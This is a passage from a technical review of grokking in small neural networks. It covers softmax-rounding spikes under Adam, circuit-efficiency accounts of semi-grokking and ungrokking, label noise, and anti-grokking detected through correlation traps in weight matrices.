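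The formula shows that the process depends heavily on Adam. With a learning rate of 0.001, 97 answers and r = 5 × 10⁻⁸, plain gradient descent would need about 200 billion steps for the averages to grow by a factor of e. But when gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is 100,000 at the usual settings, so the same growth takes only about 2,000 steps.

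Liu, Cao and colleagues tested this by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the training loss reached exactly zero. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as with Adam. Adam recovers from such spikes because it adapts its step size, but with plain gradient descent the network diverged permanently.

Inflation eventually reduces some examples' margins below the collapse threshold, and the gradient of the correct answer suddenly returns. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimated the size of the resulting step. They assumed an average gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and a returning gradient of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With typical Adam settings, the running average a rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and √v rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The step is therefore about 0.0004, and the measured updates clustered around this size in both directions.

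A step of 0.0004 is about 40 times larger than the steps just before it, though it is smaller than the learning rate of 0.001 and would be normal early in training. Many weights change by this much at once, so the network's predictions become almost random and the loss jumps.

Several interventions support this explanation. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers for the loss calculation removed the spikes, even though the rest of the network stayed in 32-bit arithmetic. Subtracting the average logit gradient, which forces the gradients to sum to zero, also removed them. So did applying batch normalisation, which subtracts the average feature, directly before the last layer.

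The spikes also occur outside arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 images, they appeared in all 20 runs of four architectures (five seeds each). A fifth architecture, ResNet18, had no spikes, apparently because r fell too quickly for the feedback to build up.

### Do the spikes help networks generalise?

In Liu, Cao and colleagues' modular division experiment, each spike coincided with a rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues' observation therefore still holds, even though rounding causes the spikes, not the shape of the loss. It is less certain that the spikes caused the gains, and the listed settings for this task include only one seed.

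Liu, Cao and colleagues suggest that the spikes help by moving the network to a different region, where it may find a solution that generalises better. A spike also restores the gradients that collapse had set to zero. It could help simply by restarting learning, in which case computing the loss accurately should have the same benefit without the disruption.

Barron and colleagues built such a loss. Standard software computes the correct answer's gradient as

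1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

and they compute it in a form that is mathematically identical:

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

For m = 17, the first expression gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and the second gives −4 × 10⁻⁸. The second stays accurate until the margin m reaches about 88, where e^(−m) falls below the smallest normal 32-bit number. Unlike StableMax, it changes only the rounding, so it is a cleaner test of whether rounding error affects grokking.

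Two-layer MLPs trained on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay gave similar results with the standard and corrected losses until test accuracy reached 61%, at around step 1,250. The run with the standard loss then reached the collapse threshold, and one spike cut its test accuracy to 23%. With the corrected loss, test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. On a³ + b, a spike cut test accuracy from 60% to 21%.

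These results rule out the strong form of the older claim, since test accuracy rose to 85% without slingshots or weight decay. Spikes may do less damage in other setups, because Barron and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁶ here, far below the usual 10⁻⁸, which lets Adam magnify tiny gradients much more.

Barron and colleagues attribute the difference between helpful and harmful spikes to layer normalisation. When it comes before the output layer, a spike that inflates the earlier weights does not change the logits but makes later updates relatively smaller. This acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate, which may help. However, Liu, Cao and colleagues disabled layer normalisation in their main modular division experiments, so it does not seem to explain the gains they observed.

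### Collapse with weight decay

Weight decay does not always keep a network below the threshold. With AdamW, the weights stop changing when the normalised gradient balances the decay. Once a gradient g is much smaller than ε, its normalised size is about |g|/ε, so the balance with a decay of λ is

|g| ≈ ελ|θ|

Barron and colleagues predict that the margin m settles near ln(1/ε) because the gradients shrink in proportion to e^(−m). The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the margin settles near 16.1 and the network avoids collapse.

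The experiments on this effect used addition modulo 31 and a one-layer transformer, trained on half of the addition table with a weight decay of 1. The results table shows test accuracy averaged over three to five seeds.

| Loss calculation | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Standard, bfloat16 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
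| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Gradients forced to sum to zero, 32-bit | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

With weight decay, rounding disturbed grokking here but did not block it. At the usual ε, accuracy repeatedly dropped and recovered with the standard 32-bit loss, and the corrected loss prevented this. The final margin with the corrected loss was 17.9, close to the predicted 18.4. Rounding caused problems even in 64-bit arithmetic when ε was 10⁻¹⁶, because the predicted margin of 36.8 is just above the 64-bit threshold.

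Forcing the gradients to sum to zero removes the spikes but doesn't restore the correct gradients. After a collapse, the correct logit receives only 1/K of the gradient it should, where K is the number of possible answers, or about 3% with 31 answers. At smaller values of ε, the margin stalled near 19 and test accuracy fell below 50%. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the gradients are accurate.

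Maaz tested the first published code for the corrected loss on randomly generated inputs and found a bug that made the gradients undefined when every logit except the largest was effectively minus infinity. Transformers produce such inputs when they mask out later symbols in a sequence. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the code and state that their experiments used an internal version without the bug.

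## When does a network generalise only partly, or lose the ability on less data?

A network can settle at an intermediate test accuracy when its training set is close to the critical dataset size (semi-grokking), or when some training labels are wrong. A network that has grokked can lose the ability to generalise if it continues training, with weight decay, on a dataset well below the critical size (ungrokking). Varma and colleagues predicted semi-grokking and ungrokking from a theory about how large a network's weights must be to memorise or generalise. The evidence for ungrokking is stronger, because clear semi-grokking appeared in only about 3% of their runs.

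### Circuit efficiency

The theory assumes that one network can hold both a memorising solution and a generalising solution. Varma and colleagues call each solution a circuit, an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and treat the network's logits as the sum of its circuits' outputs. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces larger logits from the same weight norm.

Once the memorising and generalising circuits both fit the training examples, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss, so the gradient strengthens both circuits while weight decay weakens them. The more efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same weight norm, so it ends up stronger. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and then shifts its weight norm to the generalising circuit, and test accuracy rises late.

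A small model makes this exact. It contains two fixed lookup tables, one for each solution, and training adjusts only their strengths, w_gen and w_mem. Both tables give the same logits on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on the sum of the two strengths. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to

(w_gen^(1/κ) P_gen)² + (w_mem^(1/κ) P_mem)²

Here P is the weight norm that a solution needs at strength 1, and doubling the weights multiplies the logits by 2^κ. For κ below 2, the penalty is lowest when the strength is divided between solutions in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). With κ = 1.2, this is P⁻³, so a memorising solution that needs twice the norm of the generalising one gets one-eighth as much strength. For κ of 2 or more, the more efficient solution gets all the strength.

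In simulations with κ = 1.2, the model grokked when the general solution needed half the norm of the memorising solution and was learned much more slowly at first. When the general solution needed twice the norm, the test loss never fell. When the model learned both solutions equally fast, test loss followed training loss with no delay. The theory therefore depends on the general solution being slow to learn, but does not explain why it is.

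### Why memorising becomes more expensive

The critical dataset size follows from what happens when a training set gains one example:

1. If the network already predicts the new example correctly, the same weights still fit the data, and the norm needed for a given logit stays the same.
2. If the network gets it wrong, the loss on that example is high, and the network needs extra weight norm to fit it.
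3. The general rule is right about every new example, so its cost never rises.
4. A lookup table is wrong about nearly every new example, so its cost keeps rising.

Suppose each memorised example adds 1 to the squared weight norm and the general rule needs a squared norm of 1,500. Memorising then needs a smaller norm than the rule until there are 1,500 training examples, and a larger one beyond that. If the whole table has fewer than 1,500 entries, memorising always needs the smaller norm.

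Changing the strength of weight decay scales the penalties on the memorising and generalising solutions by the same factor, so it should not change the critical dataset size, though it can change how long the network takes to switch between them. Nanda and colleagues found that stronger decay turned memorisation into grokking for modulus 53, which fits this account only if the run with weaker decay ended before the network could switch.

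To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained networks that each learned only one of the solutions. Random labels produced pure memorisation, since there was no rule to find. Large training sets produced pure generalisation, which they confirmed by checking that the trigonometric rule accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the amount of data, then compared networks with similar logits. Only the norm needed for memorising rose with the number of examples.

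The measurements varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones, so the critical size differs from run to run. The random labels may also make memorising look less efficient than it is, because a network can no longer store (a, b) and (b, a) together. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, allowed for this in their memorisation tests by giving both orders the same random label.

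| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising needs more norm as data grows, and generalising does not | Networks with only one solution | Confirmed, with wide variation between seeds |
| Ungrokking begins sharply near the critical size | Retraining on subsets of different sizes | Confirmed on addition, with ungrokking on other tasks too |
| Accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of decay | The same test at several strengths | Confirmed for addition and most other tasks |
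| Training near the critical size can produce a mixture | 200 runs from scratch | At least 6 clear cases |

The last result does not strictly follow from the theory. Near the critical size, a network could instead settle on whichever solution is slightly more efficient, which would produce either grokking or plain memorisation. The small model predicts this for κ of 2 or more. A homogeneous network with two layers of weights has κ = 2, so the mixtures in real networks suggest that the penalty formula is too simple.

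### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues used the standard modulo-113 transformer and followed this procedure:

1. Train the network on all 12,769 pairs until it has learned the general rule.
2. Keep a small subset of the pairs and remove the rest from the training set.
3. Continue full-batch training on the subset until test accuracy settles.
4. Repeat with other subset sizes, seeds and strengths of weight decay.

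One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the table, with ten seeds for each. Test accuracy fell to a low level with the smallest subsets, while some runs with about 800 to 1,000 pairs settled near 70%. Final accuracy showed a sharp transition as subset size increased, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

The network had seen every pair in the first stage, including those later used as the test set, so its initial accuracy of 100% does not show that it had learned the rule. Varma and colleagues, however, describe the starting networks as containing only the generalising circuit. Nine other tasks, including other modular operations and compositions of permutations, also showed ungrokking after 100,000 steps of retraining. For most of them, the transition again came at the same subset size regardless of the strength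 of weight decay.

Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new task. In ungrokking, however, the network is trained on no new examples, and every remaining example still fits the rule it loses. The network loses the rule because memorising so few examples takes a smaller weight norm than fitting them with the rule.

The theory predicts less accurately where the transition occurs. A network that started with the rule reached about 70% accuracy on 800 to 1,000 pairs, but one run from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. They also found that, on small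 datasets, networks that started with the rule reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the runs from random weights had not found the best available solution.

### Semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking by training the same transformer from random weights on 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. They used ten seeds per size, and at least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. In the run that settled at 83% test accuracy, the accuracy first spiked several times while the training loss fluctuated within a fixed range.

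Symmetric memorisation cannot explain accuracy this high, because with training sets this size it would get only about 12% to 16% of test pairs right.

Semi-grokking is hard to find for several reasons. The memorising and generalising circuits must be almost equally strong, because a small change in their balance moves test accuracy most of the way from poor to perfect. The dataset size that balances them depends on the seed, and training near that size is extremely slow. Varma and colleagues chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size, hoping that a few seeds would produce an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising circuit.

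The label a run receives depends on when training stops. In one run on 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. An experimenter would have recorded memorisation after stopping at 5 million epochs, semi-grokking at 15 million and grokking at 20 million. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a second, more efficient version of the rule. They expect that many of their semi-grokking runs would eventually have generalised fully, so the six cases may not be final states.

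Huang and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained narrower transformers on the same addition task, using 2,000 to 4,000 pairs and 11 seeds per setting. At width 64, average test accuracy was intermediate when the network had between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, and nearly perfect when it had 3,000 or more. At width 32, the network needed about 4,000 pairs to reach that level. The intermediate range spanned about 1,000 pairs at every width.

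These averages cannot show how common semi-grokking is, because an average of 50% could mean that every run stopped halfway, or that half the runs generalised fully and the other half not at all. Huang and colleagues do show training curves with several plateaus, at width 32 and 3,000 pairs, that look like those of Varma and colleagues. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports less than 50% test accuracy on modular addition with 1,000 or 1,500 examples, which could be semi-grokking or memorisation.

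(Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks trained from scratch that never generalise. These networks have no ability to lose, so their pattern is memorisation.)

A network can also generalise partly because it is too small to memorise its training set. At width 8 with 3,000 pairs, some of Huang and colleagues' networks first memorised part of the data, then improved on training and test pairs together. The weight norm rose during this improvement, whereas it fell during grokking. Their explanation is that a network without room for a full lookup table must find the rule to reduce its training loss. As a result, with 2,600 pairs, test accuracy first rose with width, then dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, where the network could memorise everything, and rose again in wider networks.

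Removing symmetry from the data can limit generalisation much as removing data does. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) kept only one of each pair (a, b) and (b, a) for addition modulo 53. After grokking, networks trained on half of the remaining pairs reached at most 85% test accuracy, while those trained on 80% generalised fully. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the original number of examples and improved accuracy, but not to 100%.

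### Wrong labels

No rule predicts random labels, so a network must memorise them to fit its whole training set. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and measured test accuracy on correct labels. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97 for 2,000 full-batch steps, using AdamW and squared error. For each strength of weight decay, they tried 17 training fractions from 10% to 90% and 19 corruption levels from 0% to 90%.

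They sorted the results into phases. The last column gives examples from training on half the table with 35% of the labels corrupted, except where it names another condition.

| Phase | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the training labels, including wrong ones | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | No weight decay |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% | Between the limits for coexistence and full inversion | Weight decay of 5 |
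| Full inversion | At least 90% | Below 105% minus the corruption level, here 70% | Weight decay of 15 |
| Memorisation | Below 90% | At least 90% | Little data or very high corruption |
| Forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90%, after the network had generalised | Weight decay of 20 |

In full inversion, the network gave the true answer even for training examples with wrong labels, so its training accuracy was only about 65%, while its test accuracy was 100%. In forgetting, a form of joint collapse, the network performs well at first, but its training and test accuracies both fall later. Doshi and colleagues saw forgetting only with certain activation functions and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. In a further phase, confusion, both accuracies are just as low, but the network never performs well.

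The efficiency theory can explain these phases. With clean labels, both solutions fit the training data, so the strength of weight decay does not affect which one needs less parameter norm. With some wrong labels, the rule alone no longer fits all the training data, and the network needs extra norm to fit each exception. Under strong decay, the penalty on that extra norm outweighs the reduction in training loss, so the network stops fitting the exceptions. The strength of decay should therefore matter here, even though it made almost no difference to ungrokking.

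Doshi and colleagues also located the two solutions in the network's hidden units. Units that implement the rule have periodic weights, which rise and fall regularly as the input number increases. When the researchers removed the least periodic units from a network in the coexistence phase, it stopped reproducing the wrong labels it had memorised but kept its high test accuracy. When they removed the most periodic units first, test accuracy fell but the wrong labels stayed memorised. This is direct evidence that one network can both memorise wrong labels and implement a general rule.

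The 90% threshold hides partial generalisation, since a network with 60% test accuracy counts as memorising. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a network with 256 hidden units on 30% of the same addition table, using cross-entropy loss and a weight decay of 1, and averaged the results over 15 seeds. Training stopped when test accuracy had not improved for 50,000 steps, or after 500,000 steps at most.

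| Wrong labels | Test accuracy | Test accuracy after idealising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

With 10% wrong labels, the standard deviation between seeds was only 3 percentage points, so the runs consistently settled at intermediate accuracy. Test accuracy was 0.01% when these networks first fitted 99% of their training labels. The later rise to 55% therefore looks like semi-grokking, and it is far more repeatable than semi-grokking near the critical dataset size.

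The share of wrong labels alone does not determine whether a network generalises. Swaroop's networks were at or below chance with 30% wrong labels, while Doshi and colleagues' networks generalised with 35%. Doshi and colleagues used more data and trained with squared error, which they found more robust to wrong labels than cross-entropy. Their weight decay was also much stronger. At a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 15 shrinks the weights by 15% per step, compared with 0.1% in Swaroop's experiment. But their networks generalised even with no decay, so decay cannot fully explain the difference.

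The last column of Swaroop's table comes from rebuilding the network. For each hidden unit, Swaroop read off the main frequency of its weights and the position of the peaks, then replaced the weights with perfect waves of equal height. This procedure gives chance accuracy on random weights, so the information must come from the trained network. But this does not show that the network could already add, because rebuilding removes the memorised part and gives weak units as much influence as strong ones, two changes that training had not made.

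Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the same hidden structure when more labels were corrupted. They trained two-layer networks on half the table for addition modulo 113, then kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit. This brought test accuracy close to 100%, even when 80% of the labels were wrong. The discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels. A network can therefore have low test accuracy even though it has learned the rule, because memorised answers interfere with its output.

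Having to memorise unrelated data can also hold back generalisation. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 correctly labelled additions with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers. Networks then generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone.

### The objection from weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, since networks can grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour solutions with a small norm, adding to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why weaker decay slows grokking without always preventing it. But they do not measure this preference, so the theory makes no definite prediction for training without weight decay.

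Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm is essential. They trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on 35% of the table for addition modulo 113. They then trained a second network, the student, on 20% of the table for addition modulo 107, while also training it to match the teacher's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. The student generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose. When trained without the teacher, it had not generalised after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

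Singh and colleagues describe this as grokking below the critical dataset size, which they put at about 25% of the table. That figure probably reflects the length of their runs. Their student had about 2,290 training pairs, more than any of Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs, some of which generalised fully after millions of epochs. Under the theory, distillation should also lower the critical size, because memorising a list of probabilities for each example should require a larger norm than memorising one label.

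The rising norm is a more serious problem because, under the theory, the network switches to the general rule because that rule needs a smaller norm. Retraining a grokked network on a small subset with weight decay turned off would test the proposed repair. If only weight decay favours the solution with the smaller norm, the network should keep the general rule. If gradient descent also favours that solution, the network should still ungrok, but more slowly.

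## When does test accuracy collapse under continued training?

Test accuracy can collapse on an unchanged dataset in at least two ways. In anti-grokking, test accuracy declines over a long stretch of training (millions of steps in one experiment) while the network still fits its training set. The best-documented case used large initial weights and no weight decay, and adding a little weight decay nearly eliminated the decline. In joint collapse, a single update can ruin both training and test accuracy, though the network often recovers. Joint collapse occurs even with strong weight decay. Computing the loss with accurate arithmetic prevents it in one architecture but not in another.

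### The MNIST recipe

Prakash and Martin describe their experiment on handwritten digits most fully in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (2026).

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training set | 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit |
| Test set | 10,000 MNIST images |
| Network | Three layers of weights, with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units |
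| Initial weights | Standard recipe, multiplied by 8 |
| Loss | Squared error |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.0005, batches of 200 images |
| Weight decay | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit |
| Length | 10 million steps |

One epoch took five steps, so the network saw every training image two million times over ten million steps. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy then rose, peaked near step one million, and fell to about 50% by step ten million. At the final checkpoint of one run, test accuracy was 50.3% and training accuracy was 99.2%. The curves average ten runs, in which the fall began at different times but always after the network had generalised.

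Few grokking experiments run long enough to show test accuracy collapsing. For example, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that their runs stop well before this stage.

Test accuracy also fell with a multiplier of 4 instead of 8. It averaged 49% in the early phase, 89% once the network generalised, and 62% later. This is a less clean example of grokking because training accuracy averaged only 73% in the early phase, so some of the rise in test accuracy was probably ordinary learning. The later fall is just as clear, since training accuracy was 100% both when the network generalised and during the fall.

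With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then stayed on a long plateau. At this learning rate, decay removes five millionths of each weight per step, so a weight with no other updates would halve in about 139,000 steps. That is too slow to matter much while the network fits its training set, but it has a large effect over ten million steps. Without decay, the weight norm kept growing. The comparison suggests that slow weight growth contributes to anti-grokking, though it does not show which weights are responsible.

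### Why softmax rounding cannot explain the MNIST result

Softmax collapse needs a softmax, and this experiment has none. For an output z with a target of 1, the gradient of the squared error is

2(z − 1)

With squared error, the correct answer's gradient shrinks to zero as z approaches 1, as it should. Each output has its own gradient, so rounding cannot remove the correct answer's gradient while leaving the wrong answers' gradients in place. Squared error also does not reward ever-wider margins, and 64-bit arithmetic keeps ordinary rounding errors tiny.

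AdamW remains a plausible cause, because it scales up small gradients regardless of the loss. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ produces a step of half the learning rate, or 0.00025. At that rate, a weight could move by 15 in about 60,000 steps. In an earlier account of the experiment, Prakash and Martin report a first-layer weight of −14.8 after test accuracy fell. The standard initialisation, scaled by 8, starts every weight in that layer between −0.29 and 0.29. However, all the MNIST runs used AdamW, so they don't test whether another optimiser would avoid the problem.

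### Modular addition and GPT-2

On modular addition, test accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, although Prakash and Martin describe it in the abstract of that February 2026 paper as returning to chance there too. Test accuracy averaged 97% over the checkpoints they label as grokking and 68% over the later ones, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. One late checkpoint that they examined in detail scored 60%.

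The addition network had the same dimensions as the standard modulo-113 transformer and used no layer normalisation. Neither paper lists the network's optimiser, weight decay or arithmetic precision. If it was trained with cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic, as in most such experiments, rounding error could have contributed to the fall in test accuracy. The argument that rules out softmax rounding as the cause on MNIST therefore does not apply to this network.

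The network retained at least part of the trigonometric rule after its test accuracy fell. Prakash and Martin measured how much of the embedding's energy (its squared size, divided up by frequency) belonged to the three frequencies that the rule used. The share was 89% at a checkpoint with perfect test accuracy and 12% at the checkpoint with 60%. Those three frequencies were still the strongest, but many others had grown. Prakash and Martin also averaged the logits over all pairs, according to how far each candidate answer was from the correct one. The same three frequencies dominated this average, and the strongest had about 48 times as much power as before the fall. This is evidence that the rule's signal survived in the logits, but because averaging cancels errors that differ from pair to pair, it doesn't show that the network still applied the rule cleanly to each pair.

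In the language experiment, Prakash and Martin trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer to combine facts. From "h has relation r₁ to m" and "m has relation r₂ to t", it had to infer the entity two steps from h. The artificial world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training set held every single-step fact and a sample of the two-step conclusions, and the main test used other two-step conclusions from the same facts. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.001, batches of 512 and mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic in 16 bits. The network memorised, then generalised, and then lost a substantial part of its test accuracy while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

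This run did use weight decay, but so little that decay alone would shrink a weight by only 14% over 1.5 million steps. The length of the decline is unclear, because the paper lists 1.5 million steps as both the length of training and the position of the first anti-grokking checkpoint. The curves for each of the two transformer experiments average only two runs, compared with ten on MNIST.

### Counting correlation traps

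Pre-grokking and anti-grokking can look the same in the accuracy curves. Prakash and Martin propose a way to tell them apart from the weights alone. For each layer, they do the following:

1. Take the weight matrix and shuffle all its entries at random. Every value stays the same, but any pattern in their arrangement disappears.
2. Call the shuffled matrix W, with N rows and M columns (N at least as large as M), and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. Each one measures how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in a particular direction.
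3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes these eigenvalues when the entries are independent random numbers.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie above the law's upper edge by more than normal random variation allows. Each of these is a correlation trap.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the counts.

For a large random matrix whose entries have variance σ², the eigenvalues lie between

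σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

The first layer of the MNIST network has 784 × 200 weights. With σ = 1, the range is 0.24 to 2.27, so an eigenvalue of 6 would be a clear outlier.

On MNIST, the average counts at the end of each phase were as follows.

| Layer and weight decay | Before generalising | At peak test accuracy | After ten million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, no decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
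| Second layer, no decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer, decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second layer, decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the addition network, none of the eight weight matrices had a trap before test accuracy fell, and each had between three and seven afterwards. In the GPT-2 experiment, traps similarly appeared as the test loss began to rise from its minimum.

The separation is less clean than the table suggests. In another check on MNIST, Prakash and Martin counted traps across all three layers at five checkpoints per phase. The average was 0 before generalisation, 2.3 during it and 34 after test accuracy fell, so some traps were present while the network still generalised. The totals also vary a great deal. One final checkpoint had about 38 traps, while the averages in the table give a total below 19, even if all ten non-zero eigenvalues of the small output layer were outliers.

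### What survives the shuffle

The name "correlation trap" is misleading, because shuffling destroys the correlations between weights. Apart from chance differences between shuffles, the result depends only on the shape of the matrix and which values it contains. A trap must therefore come from the distribution of the weights, for example a large average or a few extreme values.

Prakash and Martin prove that a single extreme weight is enough. If one entry has size |w|, the largest eigenvalue is at least w²/N, wherever the shuffle puts that entry. It exceeds the upper edge when

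|w| > σ(√N + √M)

For the first MNIST layer, the threshold is 42 times the standard deviation of the weights. If the other weights had kept their initial standard deviation of about 0.165, the threshold would be about 7, so the weight of −14.8 would create a trap by itself.

The controls on the later checkpoint rule out some simple explanations for the traps, but not that they come from a weight distribution with many large values. The unmodified layers had 38.2 traps on average over 50 shuffles. Subtracting each layer's average weight left 36.4, so a shift in the average is not the main source. Prakash and Martin also counted the traps in each layer and set that number of its largest weights to zero, which left 22.8. They conclude that traps involve more than the few largest weights. That is right, but a distribution with many large weights would give the same result, because many would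 remain after the largest few were removed.

Two other measurements support this reading. When they filled the matrices with new values drawn from the same distribution instead of shuffling the originals, the trap counts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.9993 across checkpoints. They also measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the first layer's eigenvalues after shuffling and that of the fitted law. The gap rose from about 1% before the fall to 13.5% after it. It was still 7.6% when they removed the outliers and refitted the law, so the whole distribution had changed, though the traps were the most visible part of the change.

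The trap count is still useful because it has a threshold derived from theory, which standard measures of extreme values lack. Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, tracked the decline in the GPT-2 experiment but not in modular addition.

### The layer exponent alpha

The original workshop paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, relied mainly on a different number, the layer exponent α. It describes the eigenvalues of the layer as trained, without shuffling. Large eigenvalues often become rarer according to a power law,

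density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

so a smaller α means that very large eigenvalues are more common. According to the theory behind the measure, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is close to random, a layer at 2 is ideally trained, and a layer below 2 is overfitted. The workshop paper tested only MNIST and concluded that α alone separates all three phases.

| Average α | Before generalising | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
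|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first two layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition, eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The addition experiment contradicts that conclusion, because α rose during anti-grokking instead of falling below 2, and returned almost to its value before generalisation. The difference between the two values, 4.1 and 3.9, is much smaller than the spread between layers, so α cannot distinguish the two phases on this task. Prakash and Martin write that selected layers still fell below 2, but all eight values they list are between 3.2 and 5.0. They warn that traps can distort the power-law fit, which is a reason not to rely on α once traps have appeared. Their later paper uses trap counts as its main signal.

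### Do traps cause the fall?

The most direct evidence comes from removing traps. Prakash and Martin started from the MNIST checkpoint with 50.3% test accuracy and trained for another 3,000 epochs, or 15,000 steps, in three ways. To remove a trap, they found it in the shuffled matrix, suppressed the component responsible, reversed the shuffle and put the edited weights back into the network. As a control, they changed an equal number of the largest weights by the same total amount.

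| Treatment during further training | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy | Traps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Edit the largest weights | 58.9% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
| Remove traps | 64.5% | 100% | 2.2 |

Ordinary training barely changed the accuracy, so the gains came from the edits. Removing traps worked better than the control, which suggests that the method finds harmful weights that a simple ranking by size misses. But the control, which ignores traps, achieved about 60% of the gain. Both edits left accuracy far below the 89% that the network with a multiplier of 4 averaged at its best. All three treatments started from the same checkpoint of a single run, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain.

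Other observations count against a simple causal link. The second layer of the MNIST network ended with one trap both with and without weight decay, but test accuracy fell sharply only without weight decay. Individual traps also have different effects. Prakash and Martin removed them one at a time and classified each as harmful if test error fell, useful if it rose, or inert if it stayed the same.

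They can estimate a trap's influence without test data by feeding random inputs to the network and measuring how much its output probabilities change when they remove the trap. This test's ranking correlated with the change in test error (0.85 on MNIST, 0.90 on addition and 0.71 for GPT-2), but the test cannot show whether removing a trap helps or hurts. They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but have not tested what those traps do.

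The theory they cite does not settle the direction of the effect either. It concerns linear regression in which the inputs vary more in one direction than in the others. Let c be the number of features per training example and γ the extra variance in that direction. The extra variance is detectable when γ exceeds √c. It raises test error when γ is below c(c − 2) and lowers it when γ is above that. With four features per training example, detectable extra variance therefore raises test error for γ between 2 and 8 and lowers it beyond 8. The theorem supports the idea by analogy only, because the extra variance is in the data, whereas a trap is in a shuffled weight matrix.

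Traps are best seen as a sign of abnormally large weights, some of which damage generalisation. The removal test shows that editing those weights recovers part of the lost accuracy, but not why the weights grew or whether traps started the decline. Removing traps continuously from the moment of peak accuracy would be a stronger test, because it should prevent the decline if traps cause it.

### Joint collapse is a different failure

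The joint collapses that Janati and colleagues observed on addition modulo 113 occurred despite strong weight decay on the embeddings and on the readout, the final matrix that turns internal features into logits. Weight decay therefore does not always prevent a collapse after grokking.

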